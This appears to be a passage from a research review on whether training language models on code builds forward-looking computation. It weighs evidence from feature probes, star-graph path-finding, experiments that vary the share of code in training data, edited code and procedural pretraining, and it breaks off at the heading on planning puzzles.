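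They call this strong evidence that lookahead comes from breadcrumbs and not from implicit planning.

A feature can be useful later without revealing anything about what comes next. In the artificial tasks, the stored sine of a random number gives no information about the numbers still to come, and neither does a mark showing that the previous token was A. Code offers many opportunities to store such features. In Dam and colleagues' example of the open file, a model could pre-cache the fact that the file is open for later retrieval, without predicting when the code will close it.

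The finding that code features often have high $Q$ supports the structure link less than it appears to, because the features could be storing facts about code already in the text, which would produce the same delayed effects. The lookahead test, however, covered one layer of one fairly small model and only a few tokens, and it could detect only information that a linear map can read. It could easily have missed a representation of a function's eventual purpose, fifty lines ahead.

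Neither finding shows that training on code caused the features. Rofin and colleagues studied a single finished model, trained on one mixture of data, and any model that has learned to predict code will have features for it. They also measured each feature on the texts that activated it most, so they measured code features mostly on code. The high values might therefore reflect programs themselves, in which a fact established on one line often matters on the next. That would give some support to the reward link, but it would not show that learning from code changes the model, as the structure link requires. Testing that would require comparing two models that differ only in the share of code in their training data, ideally on features unrelated to code, such as those active in stories. If more of those features were forward-looking in the model trained on more code, that would be evidence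 that training on code builds forward-looking computation in general.

### When later tokens are too easy

The losses on later tokens can teach a model to prepare for those tokens only if preparing would improve its predictions. If the model can predict them well without preparing, the losses are already low and provide almost no signal. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) showed that this can make ordinary training fail completely on the star graph, a path-finding puzzle that Huang and colleagues later analysed.

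Each problem lists the connections in random order, followed by the centre and the goal. Only one path leads back from the goal, so the simplest solution is to trace it backwards internally and then write it forwards. But during training, the model's input always contains the correct earlier part of the answer. Once the input includes the second point on the path, the model can find the third by looking up one connection in the list. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

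The cheat works for every point except the first one after the centre, where the model has to choose between paths. Once the model has learned the cheat, only the loss on that choice still trains it to trace the path, and that loss doesn't reward partial progress. A model that traces only four of five connections correctly will still usually choose the wrong path. If each of the five steps could be any of ten operations, the model would have 100,000 combinations to try, with nothing to indicate which ones were close to correct.

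Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 graphs, including a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, a different type of network. The networks learned the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than choosing a path at random. With five paths, they were right about a fifth of the time. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, which confirmed that they were using the cheat.

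The networks could solve the problem. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained them to write the path in reverse, so that each step needed only one lookup, even small models trained from scratch succeeded. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise attributes the failure to what transformers learn from next-token training, not to what they can represent.

Hiding the correct earlier points during training also removes the cheat, since the model has to work out the whole path from the graph. Networks trained this way solved new problems on some easier graphs, but in most cases they could not even learn the training examples. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the fix did not work consistently. By contrast, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that models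 trained to predict their own next hidden state as well as the next token reached close to 100% accuracy on every star graph tested.

Something like the Clever Hans cheat could limit what models learn from code. A model can easily predict `csv` in the loop by retrieving it from earlier in the code, so the loss on that token does little to train the model to represent the loop when it reaches the import.

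But an import in code is easier to learn than the first step on a star graph. Even a rough guess from a comment or file name lowers the loss on the import, so training can improve such guesses gradually, which it could not do on the graph. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test code, but they conjecture that models have a similar difficulty with stories in which the writer must settle a character's past before writing the opening conflict.

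A model that can write out its reasoning can get around the problem more easily by writing the path backwards before it answers. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), which uses star graphs to test for unwritten planning, therefore avoids reinforcement learning and trains models by next-token prediction on the final answer alone.

Noci, Bachmann and colleagues try to train models directly to plan without writing the plan out, using a method called latent lookahead training. Before choosing a token, the model feeds its latest hidden state back in as an input, several times over. Training requires the first of these hidden states to predict the next token, the second to predict the token after that, and so on. The hidden states can all exchange information, so a prediction about a later token can change the choice of the next one. In a Sudoku, for example, two numbers may seem possible in the first empty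 cell until the model computes what must go in the third.

On 9×9 Sudoku, a small transformer trained this way solved 35.5% of new puzzles, compared with 12.5% after ordinary training. Giving the ordinary model the same number of extra positions, without training them to predict later tokens, did not help. On 4×4 Sudoku, accuracy rose from 78% to 93.5%, while ordinary models with up to 32 layers never exceeded 82.4%. On mazes, accuracy rose only from 18.5% to 21.5%.

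These were small models trained from scratch on one type of puzzle. When Noci and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained language models with the method added, the results on mathematics and logic problems were mixed and overall no better than with ordinary fine-tuning. The pretrained models seemed to have difficulty learning to look ahead this way.

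## Experiments that change the share of code in pretraining

The structure link is the claim that training on code changes how a model computes. The natural way to test it is to train several models that differ only in how much code their training data contains. Researchers have done this, mostly to find out whether code improves scores on tasks other than programming. Training a separate model from scratch for each share of code is expensive, so some early studies used existing models.

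### Comparisons with existing models

Ma, Yu and colleagues trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 100 gigabytes of text and 50 gigabytes of Python for *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023). They compared it with PanGu, an existing Chinese model of the same size trained only on text. The model trained with code scored higher on all four tests of general reasoning, but some of the gaps were small. It answered 46.1% of science questions correctly, against 45.9% for PanGu, and 28.7% of questions from China's national judicial examination, against 27.0%. The gap was larger on analogies, at 36.1% to 32.2%. The logic scores were 40.9% and 36.4%, which match 9 and 8 correct answers out of 22, so the models may have differed by only one question.

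Ma and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought reasoning, which Fu and colleagues had tentatively attributed to code training in 2022. They added a written chain of reasoning to each question, and both models improved greatly. On analogies, the code model reached 72.8% and PanGu 69.6%, a slightly smaller gap than before. But neither model had to write the reasoning itself, so the test doesn't show that either could.

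The two models differed in much more than code. Petty and colleagues point out that the code model trained on about 42 billion tokens and PanGu on about 26.5 billion, and that the models had different numbers of attention heads and slightly different training settings. A model that trains on almost 60% more tokens should do somewhat better regardless of code. The tokenizers also differed, with vocabularies of 130,044 and 40,000 tokens. The code model did worse on a reading comprehension test, where a measure of overlap with the correct answer fell from 15.3 to 8.7.

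To explain the gains, Ma and colleagues drew the data flow of a short function that calculates an average. They suggested that complex reasoning needs long dependencies, and that a model may learn to handle these from the dependencies between variables in code. This is close to the idea that started the discussion and has the same weakness, because a model can follow a variable's value by retrieval alone.

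Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, studied a narrower skill, entity tracking, which means keeping track of how things change through a text. Their test describes the contents of seven boxes and then up to twelve operations, such as moving a map from Box 6 to Box 2. The model has to state what each box contains at the end. It can answer correctly for an unchanged box by copying the original description, so the informative cases are boxes that at least one operation changed.

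"Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models" compares several open models with versions that developers had trained further on code. The models read a description of what is in several boxes, followed by a series of changes, and must say what each box ends up containing. On boxes whose contents had changed, the code versions of Llama 2 13B and 70B and DeepSeek 7B clearly beat the originals. The gains were minor for the smallest Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, and on boxes that had changed several times, neither version of these models did better than guessing.

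However, the code versions had trained on many more tokens, 500 billion more for Llama 2 and 2 trillion more for DeepSeek. Kim and colleagues had no versions trained for equally long on additional prose. They did test models with extra training on mathematics and found no consistent benefit. This suggests that the benefit doesn't come from extra training on just any structured text, but the mathematics models are a poor control because some of their datasets were far smaller, and the larger ones were used on models that had already trained on code.

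Even so, training on code could plausibly improve entity tracking. Kim and colleagues note that writing correct code requires tracking the values of variables, which is much like tracking the contents of boxes. A benefit would also fit the finding by Rofin and colleagues that many code features act mainly on later tokens, since a model could store each change as it reads it. But the text already contains everything the model needs, so it can track the boxes without predicting later text.

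### Controlling the amount of training

To separate the effect of code from the effect of more training, researchers have to decide what to hold constant. They can keep the total number of tokens the same and replace some other text with code (a fixed-budget comparison), or keep the amount of other text the same and add code to it (an additive design).

Petty and colleagues used both. Their fixed-budget models all trained on 132 billion tokens, with between 0% and 90% code. At 90%, a model saw only 13.2 billion tokens of ordinary language, so a poor result might mean that code did harm or merely that the model had too little prose to learn from. Their additive models always saw 132 billion tokens of language. If $m$ is the code share, the total is then

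$$N_{\text{total}} = \frac{N_{\text{language}}}{1-m},$$

which comes to 264 billion tokens at 50% code. Such a model has trained for twice as long as one without code, so Petty and colleagues also trained models on 264 billion tokens of language alone, and did the same for the other additive mixtures.

A fixed-budget comparison measures whether code helps a model more than the text it replaces, so the result depends on what that text is. An additive comparison without the extra baseline measures whether further training on code is better than stopping. Neither directly measures whether models learn something from code that they cannot learn from other text.

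### From no code to nothing but code

*To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest set of fixed-budget experiments. The team, at the AI company Cohere, trained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained six of the smaller models from scratch on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the data.

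On eleven tests of reasoning in natural language, the model trained on 25% code did best. Its average score was 3.4% higher than that of the model trained without code, a relative gain equivalent to going from 50 to 51.7. Reasoning scores held up until code reached 75% of the mixture, then dropped quickly, and the model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower than the model trained without any. Scores on general-knowledge questions were already 3.4% lower at 25% code, and were 31% lower at 75% and 86% lower at 100%. Programming scores rose steadily with the share of code.

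The model trained only on code kept four fifths of its reasoning score, but the tests included tasks with only a few possible answers, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model that guesses still gets many of these right, so the relative changes in score are hard to interpret as changes in ability. A gain of 3.4% could also be partly due to chance, since there was only one model at each share of code.

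The paper's best-known result, a gain of 8.2%, comes from a different experiment. In it, a model trained first on equal amounts of code and text, then on 200 billion tokens of text with 10% code mixed in. A model that started on code alone before switching to the same text gained 8.8%. A model that trained on the equal mixture throughout gained only 3.2%. All three gains are relative to a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text in a single phase, so the two larger gains could partly come from training in two phases.

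This is the most encouraging result for the structure link in these experiments. Something the model learned from code seems to have survived 200 billion tokens of mostly ordinary text, or to have made the model better at learning from that text. We can't tell from the scores what it was. It could be better retrieval, since code repeats names so often, or habits of preparing for later text.

Code also helped at the end of training. Aryabumi and colleagues trained the model with the 8.2% gain on another 40 billion tokens of high-quality data. Its reasoning score rose by a further 3.6% when 20% of this data was code, but did not improve when the data contained no code.

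### Which tasks gain and which lose

Opposite effects on different tasks can cancel out in an average over many benchmarks. Petty and colleagues looked for such effects in models with 374 million parameters. They trained five models on each data mixture, each from a different random starting point, which makes it easier to distinguish the effect of code from random variation.

The study looked particularly at whether models can combine familiar parts in new ways. One test, COGS-vf, asks a model to translate a sentence into a logical formula. For "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed", the right output is `eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake(nmod.on = *bed))`. Some test sentences put a known word in a new grammatical position, and harder ones do the same with a whole phrase. For instance, a model that has only seen "on the mat" describe objects might have to interpret a sentence where it describes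 the subject.

More code generally led to better results on this test. In the fixed-budget models, the fitted trend in accuracy on the harder sentences rose 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code. In the additive models, the slope was 16.5 points, or about 8 points over the range of code shares they covered. The additive models with code also beat those trained equally long on language alone. On COGS, an older version of the test with a more complicated output format, accuracy on the harder sentences stayed near zero.

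Because the formulas look like code, Petty and colleagues checked whether the models had only learned to write well-formed formulas. They counted how often the parentheses balanced and found little or no improvement from code. They concluded that the models had become better at assigning the right role to each word. This benefit appeared only when the output was formal. On a test of rewriting active sentences in the passive voice, accuracy fell as the share of code rose, and in the additive design the models trained only on language did better than those also trained on code.

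The models were also tested on more than a hundred tasks from BigBench, a collection of varied tests. Code helped with multiple-choice arithmetic, especially with longer numbers, although in the fixed-budget models the benefit peaked at 40% to 50% code. Code hurt performance on tasks that required knowing what English words have in common, understanding indirect answers, recalling general knowledge and reasoning about fantastical situations.

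To test whether code helped overall, Petty and colleagues fitted a trend line for each task and compared the slopes with slopes from randomly shuffled code shares. For multiple-choice tasks in the fixed-budget design, the slopes varied more than expected by chance ($p = 0.0002$) and the top quarter of slopes were higher ($p = 0.006$), but the average slope did not differ significantly. These results fit their conclusion that code strongly benefits some tasks, but do not support their broader statement that code significantly improves performance in aggregate.

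### Taking out pure code

A newer experiment had a much less favourable result. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) assembled a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and divided it into seven parts, two of which contained code. One, pure code, consisted of standalone programs, mostly from GitHub, with comments and explanations removed. The other, Code-NL, mixed code with natural language, as in notebooks, question-and-answer pages and worked problems in finance or science. It also included web markup.

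One model was trained on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the pure code. Both had the same token budget, so the second model saw proportionally more of everything else, including Code-NL. The model trained with pure code was, as expected, far better at programming, but it scored 14.38% lower on mathematics on average. It scored 0.4% higher on GSM8K, a set of relatively easy school word problems, but on harder sets it scored 22.6% lower (MATH), 47.2% lower (OlympiadBench) and 71.5% lower (Minerva-Math). Its scores on two tests of common sense were 2.1% and 2.4% lower.

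These are relative changes, and scores on hard problems can be so low that a few questions make a large relative difference. In a smaller version of the experiment, for example, Minerva-Math scores were 9.9% with pure code and 13.6% without it, a difference of 3.7 points but a relative loss of 27%.

Zhao and colleagues ran four such smaller versions to check whether their result depended on the type of model. Two were mixture-of-experts models like the main one, in which each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks. The other two were ordinary models with 1 and 5 billion parameters. In all four, pure code lowered the score on a 500-question selection from MATH, by between 2.8 and 7.4 points. But all four did better on OlympiadBench with pure code, the opposite of the main result. On Minerva-Math, the mixture-of-experts models did worse with pure code and the ordinary ones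 did better. Averaging the mathematics scores listed for each version gives a relative loss of about 3% to 6%, which is in the same direction as in the main experiment but much smaller. The results don't consistently support the claim that harder problems suffer more.

The training was also smaller than the size of the corpus suggests. For one configuration, Zhao and colleagues list 24,000 training steps of 2,048 sequences each. If each sequence had 4,096 tokens, a common length, the model would have trained on about 200 billion tokens, which is 2% of the corpus and comparable to the amounts in the earlier experiments.

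In a further experiment, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish programs from ordinary prose, then used it to find text organized like code in their mathematical data. It picked out long, indented solutions with explicit subgoals, separate cases and checks. When they replaced some of the other mathematical text with these solutions, average mathematics scores rose by 17.6% and programming scores fell by only about 1%. However, scores on GSM8K fell by 6.3%.

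The selected solutions had an average length of 2,821, compared with 531 for an ordinary mathematics collection, so models may have benefited from seeing more complete worked answers. If so, they learned from written plans and intermediate steps. This would help an agent that writes out its reasoning, but it gives no reason to expect more preparation in the hidden states.

### Why the results differ

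The experiments are less contradictory than their conclusions suggest, because they compared different things:

| Experiment | What counted as code | What took its place | Effect of more code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aryabumi and colleagues | Programs, and markup in some mixtures | General text without code-related sites | Small gain in reasoning, loss of knowledge |
| Petty and colleagues | GitHub files, including comments | General web text | Gains on formal output and arithmetic, losses on language and knowledge |
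| Zhao and colleagues | Standalone programs without comments | All other data, including mathematics and Code-NL | Large gain in programming, loss in mathematics |

The two experiments differed most in their baselines, the models trained without code. Aryabumi and colleagues removed GitHub and the question-and-answer site StackExchange from their text, so their baseline saw almost nothing that resembled code. Zhao and colleagues' baseline still saw all the notebooks, tutorials and programming questions. If a model gets most of the benefit from its first exposure to such material, adding code would help in the first experiment and do little in the second, even if pure code and mixed text were equally useful.

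Zhao and colleagues instead think the mixed text produced the gains that others attributed to code. They did not test this directly, since they never removed Code-NL. Results from Aryabumi and colleagues offer some support. When they replaced 15% of the data for a code-only model with software discussions, StackExchange pages and notebooks, its reasoning score rose by 6.3%. Replacing 20% with markup raised it by 2.8%. But a model trained only on code would probably benefit from almost any additional prose. The largest gain in this series, 9%, came from replacing 10% of the data with high-quality synthetic Python problems, which suggests that the quality of the code matters too.

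Zhao and colleagues' pure code, with its comments removed, may be an especially poor source of practice in anticipation. A comment at the top of a file is one of the best clues to what an import is for, so without comments a model gains less from working out what the program will do. Petty and colleagues kept comments in their data and speculated that pairing code with a description of what it does might be important for other tasks. None of these experiments compared the same programs with and without comments.

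The data that replaces the code matters just as much, particularly for mathematics. If pure code made up a fifth of the corpus, removing it would give every other part 25% more tokens, including mathematics. The model without code would then do better at mathematics partly because it had trained on more of it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. In Petty and colleagues' experiment, code replaced general web pages, which contain little mathematics. Code is full of numbers and formulas, so it may have given the model more practice with arithmetic than those pages would have. The two results could both be right, because code may help with mathematics when it replaces ordinary prose and hurt when it replaces mathematics.

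Model size is a less likely explanation for the disagreement. The smaller of Zhao and colleagues' ordinary models, at 1 billion parameters, was within the range that Aryabumi and colleagues tested, and it also did worse at mathematics with pure code. The choice of benchmarks probably matters more. Aryabumi and colleagues averaged scores on question answering, sentence completion and similar tasks, with no separate score for mathematics, so their gain and Zhao and colleagues' loss were measured on different tests.

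Model size may still change the effect on particular tasks. In *The Magic Correlations*, a study from Google, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters and calculated how their scores correlated with the share of code. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence implies another, the correlation was 0.12 in the smaller models and −0.68 in the larger ones. The correlation also differed between similar tasks. In the larger models, it was −0.77 on questions about everyday physical objects but 0.51 on questions about social situations. Fan and colleagues suggest that code lacks descriptions of the physical world but may help with more abstract reasoning.

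These figures come from only nine mixtures at each model size, with code shares of 25%, 35% or 45%. With so few mixtures, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The −0.68 for MNLI barely passes, and the 0.51 for social questions does not. With twenty benchmarks and two model sizes, a few correlations would pass by chance.

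As code rose from 25% to 45% of the mixture, web text also fell from 65% to 25%, and reference material such as Wikipedia and scientific papers rose from 10% to 30%. A negative correlation with code could therefore equally well be a positive correlation with web text. This probably explains why HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday description, had one of the strongest negative correlations. Because every mixture contained at least 25% code, the study can't show whether a model needs code at all. It is mainly useful here as a warning that code may affect small and larger models differently.

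An experiment to settle the disagreement would train four models, one for each combination of including or excluding pure code and including or excluding mixed text. It would replace any excluded text with the same general prose and keep the amount of mathematics fixed. The safest conclusion from present evidence is that a moderate share of code can help with some non-programming tasks, especially compared with training on no code-related text at all, and that it usually reduces knowledge of the world somewhat.

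### How much planning the benchmarks require

Hardly any of the benchmarks in these studies require planning, and none tests agents. Most are multiple choice. Fan and colleagues scored all twenty of theirs by giving the model each possible answer and checking which one it assigned the highest probability. Ma and colleagues used a similar method for most of theirs. A model tested this way doesn't have to write anything, so it has little chance to benefit from preparing for later text.

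Kim and colleagues say entity tracking is important for planning, and it is, since an agent that loses track of its situation cannot plan well. But their test gives the model all the operations, so the model only has to work out the result. The test would measure planning if the model had to find the moves that lead to a target arrangement.

In the translation tasks that Petty and colleagues used, the input sentence largely determines the output. BigBench is broad enough that some of its tasks may involve planning, but the individual tasks they discuss test arithmetic, language and knowledge. Aryabumi and colleagues also had models answer 200 open-ended requests, and another language model, acting as judge, chose the answers from models trained with code somewhat more often. A good long answer may need some planning, but the comparison measured overall quality, which also depends on many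 other things.

Programming exercises are better candidates for testing lookahead, because an early choice of data structure can determine whether the rest of a program works. Training on code greatly improves scores on them, but it would do so even if the model learned only syntax and common solutions, so these gains cannot show that lookahead improved.

Results on the hardest mathematics were mixed. Pure code lowered scores on OlympiadBench in Zhao and colleagues' main experiment but raised them in the four smaller versions. If code taught models to prepare for later text in general, it might be expected to help with these problems, because a solver often has to see roughly how a proof or calculation will end before choosing the first step. But even a consistent gain would be ambiguous evidence of such preparation, because a model can also work through a problem in writing and correct itself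 along the way.

Only Zhao and colleagues examined the internals of their models. They recorded which experts processed each kind of text and found that removing code from the training data considerably changed which ones processed programs. So the data affected the model's internal organization, but the choice of expert doesn't show whether its computation serves the next token or a later one. Probes could help determine this, and the six models that Aryabumi and colleagues trained with different shares of code would be good ones to test.

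## Experiments that alter the code or replace it with rule-generated data

If training on code builds lookahead, the likely reason is that distant parts of a program depend on each other. But code is also tidier than ordinary web text, its layout shows how a solution fits together, and it often comes with comments that explain the solution. Changing the share of code in the training data changes all of these at once. To separate their effects, researchers have edited the code before training on it, or replaced it with artificial sequences that contain almost nothing but such dependencies.

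### Editing the code

Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, collected 120,000 programming requests with solutions in ten languages and produced thirteen altered versions of the solutions. They then fine-tuned models from five families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each version. Some of the edits look like this when applied to a program that removes vowels from a string:

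| Edit | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | `for char in input_string:` | `for var_4 in var_1:` |
| Swap comments with other programs | `# Process and print the result` | `// Queue for processing nodes` |
| Remove whitespace | `'.' + char.lower()` | `'.'+char.lower()` |
| Convert to pseudocode | `if char not in vowels` | `IF not vowel THEN` |
| Convert to a flowchart | `if char not in vowels:` | `[Read char] → {Vowel?}` |

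Nearly every edit lowered scores compared with unaltered code. Edits to syntax and layout lowered them more than edits to names, keywords and comments, especially on mathematics and programming. Even absurd or misleading comments often did little harm, so explanations in the comments don't seem to be the main source of the benefit of training on code.

Waheed and colleagues count pseudocode and flowcharts as changes to structure, but both often matched or beat real code on everything except writing programs. Numbered steps in plain English generally did worst. A compact outline of a procedure seems to work about as well as a program that runs, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that mathematical solutions organized like code improved mathematics scores.

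None of the thirteen edits specifically breaks the links between definitions and uses. Renaming, for example, gives a variable the same placeholder everywhere, so a model can still retrieve it from earlier in the program. The pseudocode edit comes closest to testing anticipation, because its instructions included removing type declarations and calls to specific libraries. A model might have to anticipate later code to predict these, yet removing them did little harm to performance outside programming. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because every example began with a request that described the program. A model could choose an import by reading the request, so even the unedited code required little anticipation.

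A more direct experiment would pretrain one model on ordinary programs and another on programs in which every use of a variable refers to a random variable from the same file, which would remove the dependencies but keep the syntax. A third model could train on files with the imports moved to the end, where it could retrieve the library names from the code above instead of anticipating them.

### Sorting code by complexity

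Another approach is to leave the programs intact and choose which ones to train on. In *Not All Code Is Equal*, Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted programs by length and by cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program, which rises with each loop or `if`. One dataset contained many solutions to the same problems, so complexity could vary while the task stayed the same. In the other dataset, the more complex programs were mostly solutions to harder requests. For each dataset and each measure, they made five training sets of increasing complexity and a mixed control set, each with 8,087 examples. They fine-tuned six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on each set and tested them on six reasoning benchmarks.

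Twist and colleagues report that scores typically peaked at middle complexity. In both datasets, for instance, the Qwen models did best on the set of programs that averaged about ten paths, although this was the second-simplest set in one dataset and the most complex in the other. But Mistral 7B did best on very simple or very complex code, and the Llama models often got worse as the number of paths increased.

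Their headline result is that a set of limited complexity beat the mixed control in 83% of experiments, meaning that the best of the five limited sets outscored the one control in 20 of 24 comparisons. If complexity made no difference and scores varied at random, each of the six sets would be equally likely to come first, so the best of the five would still beat the control five times out of six, or 83%. The figure is therefore no evidence that limiting complexity helps.

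The individual scores also suggest a small effect. When Qwen2.5 7B trained on alternative solutions sorted by number of paths, its average over the six benchmarks ranged only from 41.5% to 42.5%, and the mixed control scored 42.2%. On the other dataset, the range was wider, from 38.2% to 41.1%, but the control scored higher than all five sets, at 41.3%. The same model scored 36.3% after training on ordinary conversations. Code may only have done less harm than the conversations, because the models had already learned to follow instructions and the results include no scores from before the fine-tuning. Mistral scored 5% on GSM8K's school word problems after training on conversations and between 27% and 60% after training on the alternative solutions. Differences that large probably have more to do with how Mistral presented its answers than with how well it reasoned.

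More complex programs were also longer. Among the alternative solutions, the average length rose from 38 lines in the set with the fewest paths to 170 in the set with the most. Longer programs can contain longer dependencies, so if those dependencies explained the benefit, scores should have risen steadily across the sets, but they did not. Still, 8,087 examples are very few compared with pretraining, where a model would have far more opportunity to learn from distant dependencies.

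### Sequences with rules but no meaning

Rule-generated sequences allow a much cleaner test of dependencies. A model trains briefly on them before it trains on ordinary text, a method known as procedural pretraining or pre-pretraining. One of the simplest tasks appears in Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*. An example sequence is

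`123P|21`

Each digit puts an item on top of a stack, and `P` removes the top item. After three digits the stack holds 1, 2 and 3, with 3 on top. `P` removes the 3, and the bar ends the input. The model then has to list the remaining items from the top down, which are 2 and then 1.

The input is random, so the model cannot predict the next digit, and training scores only the tokens after the bar. A model could leave all the work until then, but anything useful it computes while reading the input can only help with later tokens. This computation is forward-looking in the broad sense, although it only records what has already happened and does not predict what comes next.

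Other tasks include copying a sequence, removing repeated items and sorting. Some researchers use cellular automata, in which a row of zeros and ones changes step by step according to a fixed rule. Others use bracket languages. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) found that the most useful language contained sequences such as `([{])}`, in which every bracket must close but pairs may cross. A one-billion-parameter model trained first on this language reached its usual loss on English with 33% fewer tokens in total. Starting with random strings made models worse, so the benefit did not come from extra training alone. Too much training on brackets was also harmful. Closing these brackets, like closing brackets in real code, requires retrieving information from earlier in the sequence.

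Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, extended the method to code and mathematics. After training on about 2.1 million rule-generated tokens, models needed 55% of the usual web text and 67% of the usual code to reach the same loss. Those tokens amounted to 0.3% of the full web dataset and 0.2% of the code dataset. On mathematics, 10.4 million tokens reduced the data needed to 86% of the usual amount. A code model with 124 million parameters solved some MBPP problems after training on rule-generated data, while the same model without that training solved none in up to 80 attempts at each.

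To find out which skills improved, Jiang and colleagues trained much smaller models on single tasks. One task listed 30 key-value pairs and asked for the value paired with one key. First training on nested brackets raised accuracy from about 10% to 98%. The benefits disappeared when the researchers shuffled the tokens within the warm-up sequences, even though the models saw the same tokens. The experiments on code lack this control, which shows that order and dependency can help a model even when the text means nothing.

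The size of the benefit is less certain. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a replication by Riazhskykh and colleagues found the gain from bracket languages to be inconsistent across model sizes, tokenizers and languages. It also cites Stern and colleagues, who found that such a warm-up was no better than spending the same computation on ordinary text. When they added the warm-up to the usual training, it helped only if the model then trained on little text.

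### Where the benefit sits in the network

Each transformer layer has an attention component and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Jiang and colleagues tested which of the two was responsible for the benefit by keeping one after the warm-up and resetting the other to random values.

For Java code without comments, keeping only the attention parts helped most. For Wikipedia and general web text, the MLPs mattered more, and a model that kept only its MLPs needed only 42% of the usual web text. For documented code and written mathematics problems, which mix language with formal structure, keeping both generally helped. In the 2025 experiments, Shinnick and colleagues found that keeping everything could be harmful. A small model that had learned to copy sequences scored 18.8% on the recall task when they transferred the whole model and 99.0% when they transferred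 only its attention. Its MLPs had apparently learned something about copying that interfered with recall.

Memory could explain why attention matters for code, because transformers use attention to retrieve earlier text. The result for prose is harder to explain, because researchers often think of MLPs as storing facts, and these sequences contain no facts about the world.

Researchers often reset the parts of a model that represent its vocabulary before switching it to ordinary text. *Logic Before Language* (2026), for example, trains a model on derivations in symbolic logic, then gives every token a new, random representation before training on English. Any remaining benefit must come from the model's other layers.

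Fittschen and colleagues identified one such benefit by first training models with 127 million parameters on English, German, Turkish or bracket sequences, resetting the vocabulary, and then training the models on other English text. The three human languages gave by far the largest early advantage. Most of it came from an induction circuit, a small group of attention heads (separate units within attention) that completes repeated patterns. In the text `a b c a b`, for example, a head in an early layer records at the position of `c` that the previous token was `b`. When `b` appears again, a head in a later layer uses that record to find `c` and predict it.

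The record at `c` is useful only if `b` appears again, like the marks in Rofin and colleagues' artificial task. The circuit therefore prepares information for later positions but uses it only for retrieval. Fittschen and colleagues copied the circuit and the first layer from a model warmed up on English into a model with otherwise random weights. After 30 million words of further training, the new model had 79% of the full advantage. Resetting the same components in the original model left only 6% of the advantage. A circuit they built by hand, without copying any weights, provided all of it.

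But most of the advantage disappeared once models without a warm-up formed their own induction circuits, which took about 30 million words or less. After 300 million words, the bracket warm-up was slightly better than the English one, even though it had never produced an induction circuit. If code mainly helped by teaching this sort of retrieval, the benefit would end very early in a large model's training, which covers trillions of tokens.

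### Gains that last

At least one benefit of the stack task lasts longer. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) used the task as a warm-up, making up about 1% of the training tokens, for models with 135 and 360 million parameters. The models then trained on up to several billion tokens of educational web text before being fine-tuned on questions that require several facts. On MuSiQue, one of three sets of such questions, the warm-up raised the smaller model's score by 3.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with the correct answer. It had not improved that model's predictions of ordinary text.

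The improvement came mostly on questions in which each step depends on the one before, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. There was no consistent gain on questions that compare or combine separate facts. In a more controlled test, the model received ten linked points in random order and had to name the point a given number of links from a starting point. A small model that had the stack warm-up and then language training learned to follow up to four links almost perfectly, while one trained only on language before the test did not master four.

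This test is the closest the stack task comes to lookahead. Being able to follow several links without writing them down would help on the star graph, for example. But the question specifies where to start and how far to go, so the model never has to choose between paths or work back from a goal.

Shinnick and colleagues also replaced the stack with a queue, in which each removal takes the oldest item instead of the newest. The inputs were the same and both tasks need memory, but the queue did not help, possibly because it is easier to track. The items left in a queue are always the most recent ones, so the model only needs to count removals. In a stack, which items remain depends on the exact order of additions and removals. If this explanation is right, the useful skill is updating a changing state step by step, which takes more than remembering the input. That would also fit Kim and colleagues'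 finding that models with extra training on code track entities better.

Training on the stack task helped most at the very start, less in the middle of language training, and not at all at the end. Aryabumi and colleagues likewise found that the benefit of early training on code lasted through a long period of training on mostly ordinary text, though the early code made up far more than 1% of their training data.

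The share of artificial data in a training mixture matters. In *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (Rubin, 2026), 70% of every mixture was ordinary Python. The other 30% combined programming exercises with artificial tasks involving skills such as executing programs, searching and planning. After the same fine-tuning, a model solved 22.6% of HumanEval's 164 problems within 20 attempts if artificial tasks made up a quarter of that 30%, 19.5% if they made up none of it, and 15.9% if they made up all of it. A model pretrained only on ordinary Python solved 16.5%. The gain from 19.5% to 22.6% is five problems. Rubin fine-tuned every model on the same exercises that appeared in pretraining, which may have favoured mixtures with many of them.

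### Puzzles that require planning

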